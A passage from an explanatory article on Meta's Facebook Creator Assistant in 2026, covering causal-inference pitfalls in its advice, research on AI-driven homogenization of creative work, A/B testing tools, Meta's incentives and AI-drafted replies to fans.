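Suppose all 12 evening Reels were about cooking and all 18 morning ones were about gardening. Any difference between the groups could come from the hour or the subject. Crediting the hour with an effect of the subject is an example of confounding. No statistician or language model could separate the two effects with these data. To separate them, the creator would have to post some cooking Reels in the morning and some gardening Reels in the evening.

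Facebook's own decisions can also be confounders. A creator who joins Creator Fast Track and switches to shorter videos in the same week may credit the shorter videos with views that came from the program's extra distribution.

A large audience doesn't solve this problem. A Reel's 6,000 views provide plenty of evidence about how people responded to that one cooking video, but the creator needs many Reels to learn whether cooking Reels do better in general.

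### The Reel after a hit

A Reel that follows a hit usually does worse, whatever the creator changes, because a hit is normally partly due to luck and the next Reel is unlikely to be as lucky. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

Suppose each of a creator's Reels gets 2,000, 5,000 or 8,000 views by luck alone, with equal chances. After an 8,000-view Reel, the next one does worse two times out of three, so if she changed the music in between, the new music will usually look like a mistake. After a 2,000-view Reel, the next one averages 5,000 views and does better two times out of three, so whatever advice she followed will usually seem to have worked.

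### How far anyone can predict popularity

Regression to the mean is stronger when luck plays a larger part, so the value of an explanation depends on how much of a post's popularity is due to luck. Researchers have studied this by trying to predict popularity.

Prediction is easiest once people have started watching. Szabo and Huberman (2008), in *Predicting the popularity of online content*, studied YouTube and Digg, a site where users voted on news stories. They could forecast a Digg story's popularity 30 days ahead "with remarkable accuracy" from two hours of activity, but needed ten days of data to do as well for YouTube videos. Such forecasts come too late for a creator who is deciding what to film.

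Predicting popularity before publication is harder but not hopeless. *The Pulse of News in Social Media* (Bandari, Asur and Huberman, 2012) used the properties of news articles to predict which range of popularity each would reach on Twitter, and was right 84% of the time. How impressive that is depends on how many articles fell into each range. If 70% fell into the lowest, always guessing the lowest would be right 70% of the time. *To Post or Not to Post* (Abbar, Castillo and Sanfilippo, 2018) found that a new article's popularity correlated with that of similar recent articles, which gives some support for advice based on current trends.

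*Predictability of Popularity* (2016) reports a less encouraging result. Models using detailed information about a tweet and its author explained less than half of the variance in popularity, meaning the spread between popular and unpopular tweets. Even explaining half the variance reduces the typical prediction error by only about 29%. Who posted a tweet also usually mattered more than its content. A creator's own Reels all come from the same account, so the most useful predictor can't explain why some did better than others.

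These studies covered text, news and older platforms, and Facebook may now be able to predict more. Meta's Susan Li told investors in July 2026 that the company's largest ranking models could "identify high-quality new Reels at creation", but Meta gave no accuracy figure. Such predictions also matter to creators, because since November 2026 they have been able to upload a draft to the assistant for feedback before posting, according to Hutchinson.

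A model can accurately predict how well a Reel will do without explaining why. In the example above, it could correctly predict that evening cooking Reels will do well but have no way to determine whether the food or the hour is responsible.

### How well language models infer causes

Language models have often made the mistakes described above. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 75 questions about cause and effect. The researchers generated the data themselves, so they knew the correct answers. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, earned 43% of the available marks when it could write code to analyze the data.

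Each problem came in five versions, and the wording made a large difference to the scores. The easiest version included the name of the confounder and an instruction to adjust for it, while the hardest included only the question of whether one thing affected another. With code, o4-mini scored 57% on the easiest versions and 33% on the hardest. Without code, it scored 61% and 18%. A creator who asks what made one Reel better than the others is asking a question like the hardest version, because she doesn't suggest that the subject might explain the apparent effect of the hour.

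Some models also gave answers that fit a plausible story rather than the data. Du and colleagues gave three models the same health data about an invented drink under two brand names, HealthPlus and UltraSugar. Two of the models classified HealthPlus as beneficial and UltraSugar as harmful, whatever the data showed. The third classified the drink as beneficial every time. An assistant with the same weakness might credit a Reel's success to a popular song because that explanation sounds plausible.

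In another test, the models were given real figures on research grants in the Netherlands. Every model tested attributed differences in the figures to a cause, although careful analysis shows that the differences could have been random. Recommending evening posts because one Reel got 60,000 views would be the same error.

The models in that study are now old. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer ones in October 2026 on simulated systems such as greenhouses and data centers. Something had gone wrong in each system, and the model had 15 experiments to find the cause among about 25 controls and recommend a fix. To pass, it had to recover at least 90% of the possible improvement and give a mostly correct account of the cause. GPT-6 Astra passed in 43% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%.

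The models did much better on simpler questions that already named the possible cause and its effect, with nine of 17 scoring at least 96%. Deciding what to test and explaining why a fix worked were both harder. Only 55% of the successful fixes came with a correct explanation. When two independent causes had each done part of the damage, no model repaired more than 6% of the systems. A Reel's success may well have several causes too, such as the opening, the song and the people Facebook showed it to first.

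Meta has not named the assistant's model, so neither study measures Creator Assistant itself. But the models in Chen and colleagues' study had an advantage over the assistant because they could change a control and see what happened. The assistant has only the results of Reels the creator has already posted.

### What Meta could add

Meta has far more information than any creator. It knows which users saw each Reel, what else they watched and how millions of other Reels did. In principle, it could answer the question about evenings by comparing thousands of creators who posted similar cooking videos at different hours. A single hit would have little effect on the result, and the analysis could adjust for subject, length and number of followers. Some confounding would remain because, for example, people who post in the evening may have day jobs and less time to edit.

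Such a comparison requires a record of what each video contains, and Meta has been building one. In July 2026 Li said that a large language model was automatically analyzing every public Reel and feed post on Instagram on dimensions "from topics to tone". The company was working to include more of Facebook. If Creator Assistant has access to this kind of analysis, it could detect that all the evening Reels were about cooking, which a table of views and posting times doesn't show. Meta did not say whether the assistant uses such analysis.

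An explanation can also be useful without being right if the creator tests it. The mechanic has to film another Reel anyway, and opening it with a squealing brake takes almost no extra work. Chen and colleagues tested a simple procedure that used no language model. It ranked the controls by correlation, then tried them, and it fixed about 51% of the systems. GPT-6 Astra fixed about 53%. Correlations can therefore be useful for choosing what to try, even though they are poor evidence of a cause.

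A creator needs more evidence when a mistake would do more harm. Trying a new opening carries little risk, but giving up gardening videos on the assistant's suggestion that cooking is more popular could lose her an audience that took years to build.

### The claim of "real change in performance"

Meta reported, without figures, a "real change in performance" from a routine of posting, analyzing the results with the assistant and refining the next post. Meta made the claim in the post that introduced the assistant, so the evidence presumably came from a trial before the launch.

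The creators who follow this routine are unlikely to be typical. Suppose 1,000 creators have access, and the keenest 200 use the assistant after every post. Their views grow by 12% over a few months, while those of the other 800 grow by 4%. If those 200 were already growing at the same rate before they had the assistant, its true effect could be zero, despite the gap of eight percentage points. Creators who find the advice useless may also stop following the routine, which leaves mostly satisfied people in the group.

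Regression to the mean could produce the same impression. A creator is especially likely to ask for help after a disappointing Reel, and the next one will usually do better with or without the advice. The time people spent watching video on Facebook also rose 9% worldwide in the year to the second quarter of 2026, so many creators could have gained views without changing anything.

Creators might also improve because they review each post and deliberately change the next one, which they could do with only the retention graph. To show that the assistant adds something, Meta would have to compare creators who use it with others who review their posts just as carefully without it.

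### Experiments that would settle the matter

The most direct test is to give the assistant to randomly chosen creators and withhold it from the rest for a few months. Random selection would make the groups similar in enthusiasm, talent and recent luck. Meta was already releasing the assistant gradually, so it could have chosen the first users at random.

The comparison must include everyone in each group, even creators who never open the assistant. Otherwise keen users would again distort the result. If 20% of those with access use the assistant and it raises their views by 10%, the whole group's views rise by about 2%, assuming all its members have similar audiences. Dividing 2% by 20% gives the 10% effect on users.

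An experiment that measures such a small difference has to be large. A common rule of thumb for the number needed in each group is:

16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference to detect)²

The standard deviation measures how much results vary. If creators' monthly changes in views have a standard deviation of 100 percentage points, detecting a difference of 2 points requires 16 × (100 ÷ 2)² = 40,000 creators per group. Facebook had around 16 million monetized accounts in 2025, so Meta could easily run this test, but an outside researcher probably couldn't.

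Even a positive result would not prove that the assistant's explanations are correct, because access might help by encouraging people to post more often. To check, Meta could give another random group an assistant that offers only general tips and see whether creators who get explanations based on their own data do better.

Individual creators can randomize too. The one with the cooking Reels could toss a coin before each post to choose morning or evening, so the hour would no longer depend on the subject. But views vary so much from Reel to Reel that she would need a lot of posts to detect a difference. If the standard deviation of her views is as large as their average, detecting a 25% difference takes 16 × (1 ÷ 0.25)² = 256 Reels at each time of day, or over three years of posting three Reels a week.

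Showing two versions of one Reel to random groups of viewers is much faster, because the subject, the hour and the creator are the same for both. Suppose 1,000 people see the mechanic's chain Reel with the squeak first, and another 1,000 see it with her introduction first. If 50% of the first group and 45% of the second watch past three seconds, the difference is five percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4.4 points. That would be reasonable evidence that opening with the squeak holds people's attention better in this Reel, though not necessarily in the next one.

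### The tests Facebook offers

Facebook has offered a limited version of this kind of test since November 2023. Meta's *Helping Creators Test Content and Earn Rewards* (2023) announced a tool that compares up to four captions or thumbnails for a Reel, then displays the winner on the creator's profile or page unless the creator chooses another. According to Creator Handbook, separate groups of viewers see the versions for 30 minutes, and the one with the most engagement wins. MediaPost's *Meta Announces Tools To Help Facebook Creators Test, Compare Content* reports instead that the version with the most plays wins.

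Later that month, Meta released a version for companies that build publishing software. *Enabling Developers to Optimize Content Performance* (Adelise, 2023) explains that Facebook shows up to four versions of a new post to part of a page's audience before publishing it, then sends the winner to everyone. The available measures include comments, shares and average watch time. Adelise's example is one video with four titles, but the description might also cover different openings.

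Social Media Today reported in 2024 that Facebook was also inviting some page managers to use "Auto A/B" testing, which automatically creates variations of a Reel's caption, cover and other features, tests them on parts of the audience and distributes the best performer. It is unclear which of these tools remained after the move to Creator Dashboard in 2026, and Meta's June posts about the assistant don't mention them.

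The caption and thumbnail tool can't test most of what a creator would ask the assistant about, such as subjects, posting times or the first seconds of the video. Half an hour may also be too short a test for a small account. If 800 people see a Reel in that time and the creator is testing four captions, each caption gets about 200 viewers. With groups that small, the share of people who keep watching would differ by five points or more between two equally good captions about a third of the time, just by chance.

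Which caption did better also depends on the measure. A caption can get more plays by attracting people who leave after two seconds, and Facebook pays nothing for those views.

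## Whether AI suggestions help creators or make their posts alike

An assistant might be good at suggesting the next Reel even if it can't reliably explain why an earlier one did well. The main worry at the launch was that it would suggest the same thing to everybody. Social Media Today wrote that the tool could "homogenize content approaches to some degree" by telling creators what to post about at any given time. Two days after the announcement, *Meta is handing you an AI content team* (2026), from the marketing newsletter Stacked Marketer, warned that creators might chase the same trending topics "until everything looks alike".

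### How posts could converge

Creators who ask Creator Assistant for ideas are all using the same product, and presumably the same language model. Language models favor likely answers, so similar questions tend to produce similar ideas. Switching to a rival's chatbot might not help much. Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett gave 22 commercial chatbots and 102 people the same tests of verbal creativity, and the chatbots' answers were more alike than the people's, according to *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026).

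The assistant also draws on the same Facebook-wide trends for everyone. Creators judge their results by the same statistics, so a format that gets more views for one baker looks attractive to other bakers, including those who never use the assistant. When they use the format too, their posts add to the trend, which may lead the assistant to recommend the format again.

The effect depends heavily on how many people take the advice. Suppose 1,000 bakers each post one Reel a week, spread evenly over 50 subjects. Two Reels picked at random share a subject 2% of the time. Now suppose the assistant recommends five trending subjects, and the bakers who follow its advice spread themselves evenly over those five. The chance that two Reels share a subject becomes:

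2% + 18% × (share of bakers who follow the advice)²

If 15% of the bakers follow it, the chance rises only to 2.4%, although each trending subject gets 47 Reels instead of 20. If half of them do, it rises to 6.5%, and if all of them do, to 20%. The increase is proportional to the square of the share who follow the advice, because the advice makes two bakers more alike only if both follow it. Variety can therefore fall only slightly while a tool is new and then fall quickly. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) also found that variety declines as more people adopt the same AI. More varied AI systems and more detailed exchanges between the user and the AI helped preserve it.

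Personal data could weaken this effect if the assistant tailors its ideas to each creator's audience and goals, as Meta says it does. A cake decorator followed by parents might get ideas for birthday parties, while a sourdough baker might get ideas for rescuing a flat loaf. The assistant could still suggest the same popular song and style of opening to both, so their Reels might look and sound alike.

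Suggestions based on a creator's own results could also lead her to repeat herself. If her posts about birthday cakes did best last month, the assistant might well suggest more of them.

### Stories, toys and chess openings

The best-known experiment on this question is Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser's *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024). They asked nearly 300 people to write a very short story. Some had no help, some could get one plot idea from an AI, and others could get up to five. Readers rated the stories in the five-idea group about 8% more novel than the unaided ones, and the less creative writers gained the most. But the stories written with AI ideas were more similar to one another. Hauser's explanation, quoted in Wharton's *How AI Shapes Creativity*, is that people who start with an AI's suggestion "get anchored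 to it".

*Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) tested whether the writers converged because they had all received similar ideas. The researchers repeated the core of the experiment but had the AI write its plot ideas as different characters. Each character's ideas were fairly uniform, but they differed enough from the other characters' ideas to keep the stories varied. This is encouraging for Meta because using creators' personal data to tailor suggestions might also keep their posts varied, but only if the suggestions differ as much between creators as the ideas did between characters.

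The loss of variety can be large. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a reanalysis of experiments in which people used ChatGPT for creative tasks. In the most extreme case, a toy design task, only 6% of the ChatGPT ideas were unique, compared with 100% of the ideas from people working alone.

The typical effect is much smaller. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined the results of 19 studies and found that AI made people's work slightly more alike. A conference version of the same analysis, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), puts the difference at 0.334 standard deviations. If similarity follows a bell curve, a random AI-assisted piece would resemble the rest of its group more closely than a random unaided piece resembles its own group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI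 made no difference.

The effect was stronger for tasks with a specific aim, such as improving public transportation, than for open-ended ones, such as listing uses for a paperclip. Asking for Reels about brake repair is closer to the transportation task. But most of the studies dealt with text, and videos of the same idea by two bakers would still differ in their kitchens, voices and unplanned moments.

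AI feedback on past work can have a similar effect. Riedl and Bogert studied 52,000 chess players who used AI to analyze their games, as *AI and jobs* also reports. The players improved, but they converged on similar opening moves. The comparison with creators who ask the assistant to review their last Reel is fair, except that a joke may stop working after thousands of people have used it, while a sound chess opening still works. Creators therefore have a reason, which chess players lack, to abandon a crowded format.

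If AI suggestions make posts more alike, creators could also have fewer hits. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity* describes a contest between a crowd of unaided people and one person working with AI. The person with AI often did better on overall quality, but the crowd scored higher on novelty and produced most of the unusual ideas. Similarly, an assistant might improve a creator's ordinary Reels while making a surprise success less likely.

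### What happened when creators got AI help

The closest real-world evidence comes from YouTube's Inspiration tab, which, like Creator Assistant, suggests ideas but doesn't make the videos. YouTube says the tab also offers hooks, outlines, titles and thumbnails. Access differed between American and European creators, so Vogel, Förderer and Tucker (2026), in *When everyone gets the same spark*, matched similar established creators and compared how output changed for those with access and those without.

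Access to the tool increased the number of videos by 4.1% and creators' total views by 12.47%, but views per video fell. These results seem to conflict, since 12.47% more views over 4.1% more videos would be about 8% more views per video. They could all be right if many of the extra views went to older videos, or if the calculations weighted large and small channels differently. The increase in output depended partly on whether creators already had the skills to carry out the suggestions. Vogel and colleagues found no evidence that the tool attracted many new creators.

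The tab did not make creators more similar to one another. Each creator did explore less, however, and their videos became more similar to their own earlier ones in both subject and meaning. The usual form of the objection to Creator Assistant, that creators will all copy the same trend, was therefore wrong about this tool.

That result probably applies in part to Creator Assistant. Both tools use a creator's own data and could encourage people to repeat what worked. But Creator Assistant also suggests trending audio and popular styles, and a study of posts' subjects and meaning could easily miss that many Reels use the same song. Reels are also often quicker to make than YouTube videos, so creators can act on a trend before it passes.

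*The Value of AI-Generated Metadata for UGC Platforms* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) provides stronger evidence of cause and effect, but on a narrower kind of help. It reports a two-week randomized experiment in August 2023 on a large Asian short-video platform, covering about 2 million people who posted videos. Roughly half of them could use AI-written titles. Access raised the number of valid watches, which for most videos meant at least seven seconds, by 1.6% and watch time by 0.9%. It did not significantly change how many videos people posted.

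Watches rose mainly because many producers hadn't been writing titles, and the tool made a video 41.4% more likely to have one. Viewers rarely noticed the titles, but the recommendation system used them to match videos to people. Views became less concentrated on the most popular videos, and producers with fewer followers gained more than others. Some of the extra watches may have been diverted from the videos of producers without the tool, so the average gain might shrink if everyone had it. Creator Assistant's advice doesn't supply missing information like this, so its effect could be smaller or larger.

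AI titles reduced valid watches by an estimated 37.9% when they replaced titles that producers would have written anyway. AI titles that producers had heavily revised did about 16.5% better than purely human ones. These two estimates are less certain than the main result because producers chose how much to revise, and those who rewrote a title may also have put more work into the video. Still, the estimates are consistent with Meta's advice to treat the assistant's suggestions as a starting point.

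AI-assisted posts on LinkedIn tend to get more reactions and comments. In *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) used detection software to score nearly a million posts from 0 to 1 for signs of AI writing. Among posts by the same author, a score 0.1 higher was associated with 1.5% more reactions and comments. If that relationship holds across the whole scale, a fully AI-written post would get about 16% more than one with no AI.

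Most of the difference came from features that don't require AI. The AI-assisted posts were longer, had fewer links and more often asked readers to comment, share or follow. Together with a few smaller features, these accounted for 92.4% of the association with engagement. Authors whose use of AI rose also posted 10.7% more often in the second half of the period, and their engagement per post rose by 5.6%. They may have started using AI because they had become more ambitious. The study covers written posts, so it provides little evidence on whether a chatbot's ideas improve a video. AI-assisted posts on different subjects could still come to resemble each other through shared habits such as asking for comments.

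*LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) modeled something much more like Creator Assistant, but with simulated creators and viewers. A language model read each creator's profile, recent results and current trends, then wrote a three-day posting plan. Watch time hardly changed. Revenue from viewers' gifts rose by 3.6%, less than the usual variation between runs, and became somewhat more evenly distributed. Because the simulated creators without the language model all followed the same fixed three-day template, the comparison can't show whether an AI planner makes creators more alike than they would be if they planned for themselves.

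### What creators report

When Meta launched the assistant, it published praise from the creator Jen Hamilton, who said of her statistics that she appreciated "having something that can break it down for me". She praised the assistant's explanations rather than its ideas, and did not mention any growth in views. Meta also wrote that creators who find the assistant useful often ask about several topics in one session, which leaves out creators who don't find it useful.

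Users of the Asian platform were mildly positive about the AI titles. In a survey of 1,925 people who had access to them, one wrote, "When I can't think of anything, it helps a bit." Others described the titles as inspiration for writing something better.

YouTube's Inspiration tab has drawn harsher reviews. Aftermath's *YouTube’s New AI Is Inspiring Content Creators To Make Their Videos Boring* collected ideas that the tab had given creators. The tab had suggested "Top 5 hidden video game secrets revealed" to people who make award-winning video game journalism. An article like this naturally features the worst suggestions, and its author was openly hostile to generative AI. But the complaint is compatible with the gains that Vogel and colleagues found, because a generic list might bring more views to an average channel and still be useless to a specialist.

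### Where Meta's interests and creators' interests part

Advertising brought in $59.4 billion of Meta's $60.8 billion in revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Meta therefore gains when creators post Reels that keep people on its apps. The Next Web asked whether the new tools would help creators build audiences or mainly keep them producing for Meta's feed, and answered "probably both".

Meta's interests align with the fictional bicycle mechanic's when she asks where viewers stop watching. If the answer helps her keep them for another ten seconds, Meta gets more viewing time and she gets more views that qualify for payment.

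A creator's interests and Meta's may differ when she asks how often to post. Suppose she makes three Reels a week, each taking four hours and earning $40. She earns $120 for 12 hours, or $10 an hour. If she makes five and the average falls to $30 per Reel, she earns $150 for 20 hours. The two extra Reels bring in $30 for eight hours' work, or $3.75 an hour. Meta probably gains from the extra videos, since it has more to show and doesn't pay for her time. She might prefer to do other work, build an audience on YouTube or take the evenings off.

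Taking time off may also hurt creators' reach more than it used to. By July 2026, over half of the recommended posts in Instagram's main feed were less than a day old, more than twice the share of a year earlier. If Facebook also favors posts this new, a creator who takes two weeks off will have little for the system to recommend.

Meta's launch posts don't list working less or earning money elsewhere among the goals the assistant can learn. Meta does say the assistant adapts to how a creator likes to work, so a creator could tell it that she wants to post only twice a week, but it is unclear how well the assistant would follow that. Meta hasn't said whether it judges the assistant by creators' earnings, their satisfaction or the number of Reels they post, and each measure could lead to different advice.

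### Competition from generated videos

Meta is also developing videos that may depend much less on creators. On July 29, 2026, Zuckerberg told investors that the company's new image and video models would add a "nearly infinite universe of personalized content" to the posts people already see from friends and creators. He expected this to make Meta's apps more useful and engaging, but did not discuss how it would affect creators' audiences.

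Meta could gain from generated videos while creators lose. Suppose a user watches 30 minutes of creators' Reels a day, and generated videos then raise the total to 33 minutes but take up 20% of it. Meta gains 10% more viewing time, while creators are left with 26.4 minutes, a loss of 12%. For creators to break even at that share, the total would have to rise by 25%, to 37.5 minutes.

Meta expects AI to help creators overall. In its launch announcement, it said AI would connect people with creators they'd love, help creators find their next idea and remove barriers to their reach. Zuckerberg added in July that language models help the recommendation system better understand what a video is about and why it is compelling. In the title experiment, better information about videos improved the matching and spread views more widely, which supports part of this argument. Creators could also use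 the new models themselves. But better matching would also help AI-generated videos find viewers, so it doesn't guarantee that people who make their own videos will keep their share.

*Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior* compares two Chinese art-sharing platforms. Creators became less active on Lofter after it launched an AI image generator, and more active on Graffiti Kingdom after it banned AI-generated art. Some may have been reacting to what each decision implied about the platform's attitude to artists, rather than to losing viewers to AI art.

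In *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) found a more direct effect on Pixiv, another art site. Illustrators who drew characters from series that AI images had flooded, such as Pokémon, cut their uploads more than other illustrators did. Facebook creators may be less exposed if viewers care who is in a video. A generated video is a poor substitute for watching a real foal being born, whereas a generated Pokémon picture can replace a drawn one fairly easily. The illustrators most exposed to AI also started avoiding the tags that AI images used most and drew characters from a wider range of series. Competition from AI may therefore push some creators toward more varied work, even if AI suggestions encourage them to repeat themselves.

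## From answers to alerts, storyboards and drafted replies, June to November 2026

In June 2026, Creator Assistant responded only when creators asked it something. Over the next five months, Meta gave it a separate app, a daily to-do list for creators, and the ability to plan videos and draft replies to fans.

### The new Creator Studio app

On June 24, 2026, three weeks after the assistant's launch, Meta announced Facebook Creator Studio, a standalone app that reuses the name of its old publishing tool. Creators can open the assistant from anywhere in the app. They first see a list of daily priorities. Meta's examples are checking how the latest post did, tracking progress toward a goal, and answering comments that need a reply.

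For the fictional bicycle mechanic, the list might show that her brake Reel has 9,000 views, that she is 200 followers short of her target and that 14 comments are waiting. She doesn't have to think of a question, which helps because many people don't know what to ask a chatbot. But Meta's software now influences what she works on first. *Facebook revives Creator Studio with AI features for creators*, from the marketing site ContentGrip, argued that such a routine could simplify creators' decisions while also standardizing the behavior that keeps them on the platform and posting.

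Meta also made stronger promises than it had at the launch. On June 4 it advised creators to treat the assistant's suggestions as a starting point. Less than three weeks later, it said the new app "shows you exactly what to do next to succeed on Facebook", but offered no new evidence that the advice worked.

A small group of creators tested the app first, and others could join a waitlist. *Meta just released a brand-new Facebook Creator Studio app for iPhone* (Hall, 2026) reported that it arrived in Apple's App Store on August 10. Two days later, according to Social Media Today's *Meta expands access to Creator Studio app*, it was open to any creator in the United States or Canada with an iPhone. Meta said that creators trying to manage their posts inside the Facebook app kept getting distracted by Reels, other people's posts and messages.

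The August version could also show creators what had worked for others with a similar audience. Such examples can mislead if they leave out the failures. If 500 mechanics open a Reel with a loud noise and 20 of them have a hit, showing only those 20 makes the noise look effective, even though 96% of the mechanics who tried it had no hit. Meta hasn't explained how the app chooses its examples or whether it takes the failures into account.

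### What the first testers achieved

Meta published three results from the test. One creator gained 4,000 followers from a single video based on the app's recommendations. Another's earnings rose by 144% in the first seven days. Testers also got more engagement after using the app to reply to more comments.

The first two results are individual successes that Meta chose to publish. If 50 people test an app and each posts four Reels, there are 200 chances for one to become popular, whether or not the app's advice is good. Meta also didn't give the starting point for the earnings figure. A 144% rise could mean going from $5 a week to $12.20, or from $500 to $1,220. On a small account, one popular Reel could easily produce that increase.

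The engagement result covers more than one person and is easier to believe, since people who get an answer often write back. But part of the increase may come from the creators' own replies, and Meta did not say whether it excluded them. If a post has 100 comments and its creator adds 40 replies, the total rises to 140 before any fan has responded.

### Two dashboards instead of one

In the June 24 announcement, Meta also said it would split Facebook's Professional Dashboard into a Creator Dashboard and a Business Dashboard over the following couple of months. Creator Dashboard would keep the full set of tools and the most detailed statistics, so the new app is more of a companion to it than a replacement.

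Meta was also moving creator tools from Meta Business Suite into the web version of the dashboard. It had recently added a post-planning calendar, bulk video uploads and more advanced statistics. Creators who plan a month of Reels on a computer would probably notice these additions more than the name change.

The split is less convenient for creators who also run businesses. A baker may post Reels for a general audience and also use Facebook to sell bread in one town. In its announcement, Meta doesn't explain how it decides which dashboard such a person gets, or whether she can have both.

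### A related assistant in Edits

Meta also built an assistant for Edits, its video-editing app, which competes with CapCut, owned by TikTok's parent company, ByteDance. It previewed the assistant in June at an invitation-only event in Los Angeles, a week after launching Creator Assistant, and let guests try it, according to The Next Web's *Meta adds an AI assistant and desktop version to its CapCut rival*. On September 30, Meta announced that Edits users would soon get it.

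Creator Assistant and the Edits assistant differ mainly in the data they use. Creator Assistant uses data about a creator's Facebook audience and posts. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta adds AI assistant to Edits* that the Edits assistant combines Instagram statistics, including follows, views, retention, likes and shares, with comments, Instagram trends and the audience's interests. Tate (2026), in *Meta introduces a new AI assistant for its Instagram creators*, also describes the Edits assistant as a tool for people who post on Instagram.

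Someone who publishes the same Reel on both apps may therefore get two sets of advice, each based on only one app's results. Meta owns the data from both apps and could compare it, but it hasn't said that either assistant does.

Creators mostly open a dashboard to see how finished posts have done, but they open Edits to make the next one. Advice to shorten an introduction is easier to follow when the video is already on the editing screen. The Next Web thought Meta also wanted to make Edits harder to leave and to stop creators from taking their statistics to ChatGPT.

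Another feature added to Edits in June may be more useful for finding out why a Reel works. Creators can make several versions of one video and test them against each other before publishing. The mechanic could use this to compare an opening squeak with a spoken introduction, provided the test shows each version to similar viewers. An assistant that suggested a change and helped creators test it would be much better able to explain a Reel's success than one that only analyzes past results.

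Meta also reported that viewers save videos made with Edits 10% more often than other videos and reshare them 2% more often. Those figures predate the assistant's general release, and people who use a dedicated editing app may make better videos anyway.

Hutchinson was unimpressed by the assistant. He argued that creators presumably won their audiences with their own ideas, and that getting ideas from a tool based partly on trends could make Instagram more generic. In the study of YouTube's Inspiration tab, creators with the tool repeated themselves more but did not come to resemble one another, which supports his worry about originality more than his worry about sameness.

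### The November update

On November 2, Hutchinson reported the largest expansion of Creator Assistant since its launch. The expansion added four functions, which require different amounts of work from the creator.

| Function | What the creator supplies | What the assistant returns | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend alerts | Nothing at the time | Notice of a trend in the creator's niche | The creator, by filming it or not |
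| Video planning | An idea | A storyboard and a shot list | The creator |
| Draft feedback | An unpublished draft | What works and what could be better | The creator |
| Comment replies | Nothing beyond the comments on a post | Relevant questions from viewers, with replies in the creator's voice | Probably the creator |

#### Alerts

In June, creators could ask the assistant what was trending in their niche. It can now alert them without being asked, which gives them a better chance of filming something before the trend ends.

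Alerts will also reach creators who would never have asked, which could make posts more alike. In the earlier example of 1,000 bakers, two random Reels shared a subject 2.4% of the time when 15% of bakers followed the assistant's trends. If alerts doubled that share to 30%, the figure would rise to 3.6%. Variety would still be high, but the overlap added by the assistant would have quadrupled, from 0.4 to 1.6 percentage points. A trend is also worth less to each creator when all her competitors have just received the same alert.

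#### Storyboards and shot lists

A storyboard sets out a video scene by scene, and a shot list names each piece of footage to film. If the mechanic types "how to stop a squealing brake", she might get a plan that opens with a close-up of the wheel and the noise, cuts to her hands removing the pad, and ends with a silent test ride. The shot list would include recording the noise before she fixes the brake, which is easy to forget and can't be done afterward.

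TikTok's AI Outline had offered something similar for a year. Meta's version could be more personal because the assistant has data on the creator's audience and past posts. It is unclear how much of that data it uses in a storyboard.

#### Feedback before posting

Creators can also upload a draft and get comments on it before publishing. The mechanic didn't get the advice to show the brake repair first until most of the people who would watch the Reel had already seen it. With a draft, she could move the repair to the start in a few minutes.

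A draft has no retention graph because nobody has watched it yet, so to give feedback the assistant has to predict viewers' response from the creator's earlier videos, other people's results or general rules about editing. If the draft is a finished video, the assistant must also analyze the pictures or the sound, and in June Meta had not made clear whether it could. YouTube's Ask Studio already had this function.

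Meta emphasizes that creators "remain in control" of what they make. That is true of these three functions, because the creator still has to film the video and choose to post it. But when the assistant drafts a reply to a fan, its text can be the finished product.

### Who approves a drafted reply

Meta first announced drafted replies as part of Creator Studio. The app picks out the comments it rates as most important and writes answers in the creator's voice. In June Meta said that creators could edit and approve each draft before it was posted. In August it repeated that "you always have the final say before anything goes live".

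Some later descriptions make the feature sound more automatic. In App Store text that Hall quoted, Meta invites creators to "instantly reply to fans and still sound like yourself". In a November article, Hutchinson called the new function "automated comment replies", but went on to describe a tool that finds viewers' questions and generates answers. Software can write a reply automatically and still need someone to press send, so the word "automated" doesn't show that Meta has dropped the approval step. Meta required approval in Creator Studio in August and probably still does, although its promise was about that app and may not cover the assistant's newer version of the feature.

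The software vendor CommsLayer told customers in *AI agent disabled on FB and IG comments* that it was withdrawing its fully automatic replies to comments because Meta was acting against "automations that mimic human activity". As precautions, the tool had answered fewer than 40% of comments and waited for random periods of up to 20 minutes before replying. CommsLayer advised customers to have the AI draft replies and a person send them, which it said still worked. This is one vendor's unconfirmed account, and Meta could exempt its own tools, but it also suggests that Meta cares whether a human sends the reply.

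Approval also catches mistakes only if the creator reads each draft carefully. Suppose a follower asks whether the mechanic's brake pads fit an older bicycle, and the assistant drafts an incorrect yes. If she is approving 40 drafts in a row, she may miss the mistake, and the follower will trust the answer because it appears to come from her. ContentGrip raised a similar concern about sponsored posts, where a careless reply could cause trouble for the brand as well as the creator.

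### Whether followers are told

Followers probably don't learn that AI drafted a reply. Neither the June announcement nor Meta's August statements mention a label. Meta's help page on labeling AI-generated content requires labels on realistic video and audio, such as a Reel with a realistic AI voiceover, but exempts images. Its examples don't include written comments.

Somewhat oddly, viewers see the label "Translated with Meta AI" when Meta's software translates the mechanic's own words into Spanish, but her followers apparently see only her name when the software writes a reply and she approves it. One could argue for treating the two differently because she has read and accepted the reply, much as a politician accepts a speechwriter's text. But fans who write to a creator often want to hear from that person, and a reply implies that she took the time to answer.

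### How people react to AI-written messages

Most followers would be unable to tell on their own whether an AI had drafted a reply. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (2023), Maurice Jakesch, Jeffrey Hancock and Mor Naaman ran six experiments in which 4,600 people judged whether a person or an AI had written online profiles. The participants did about as well as guessing. They tended to take contractions and the word "I" as signs of a human, and a reply drafted in a creator's voice will usually contain both.

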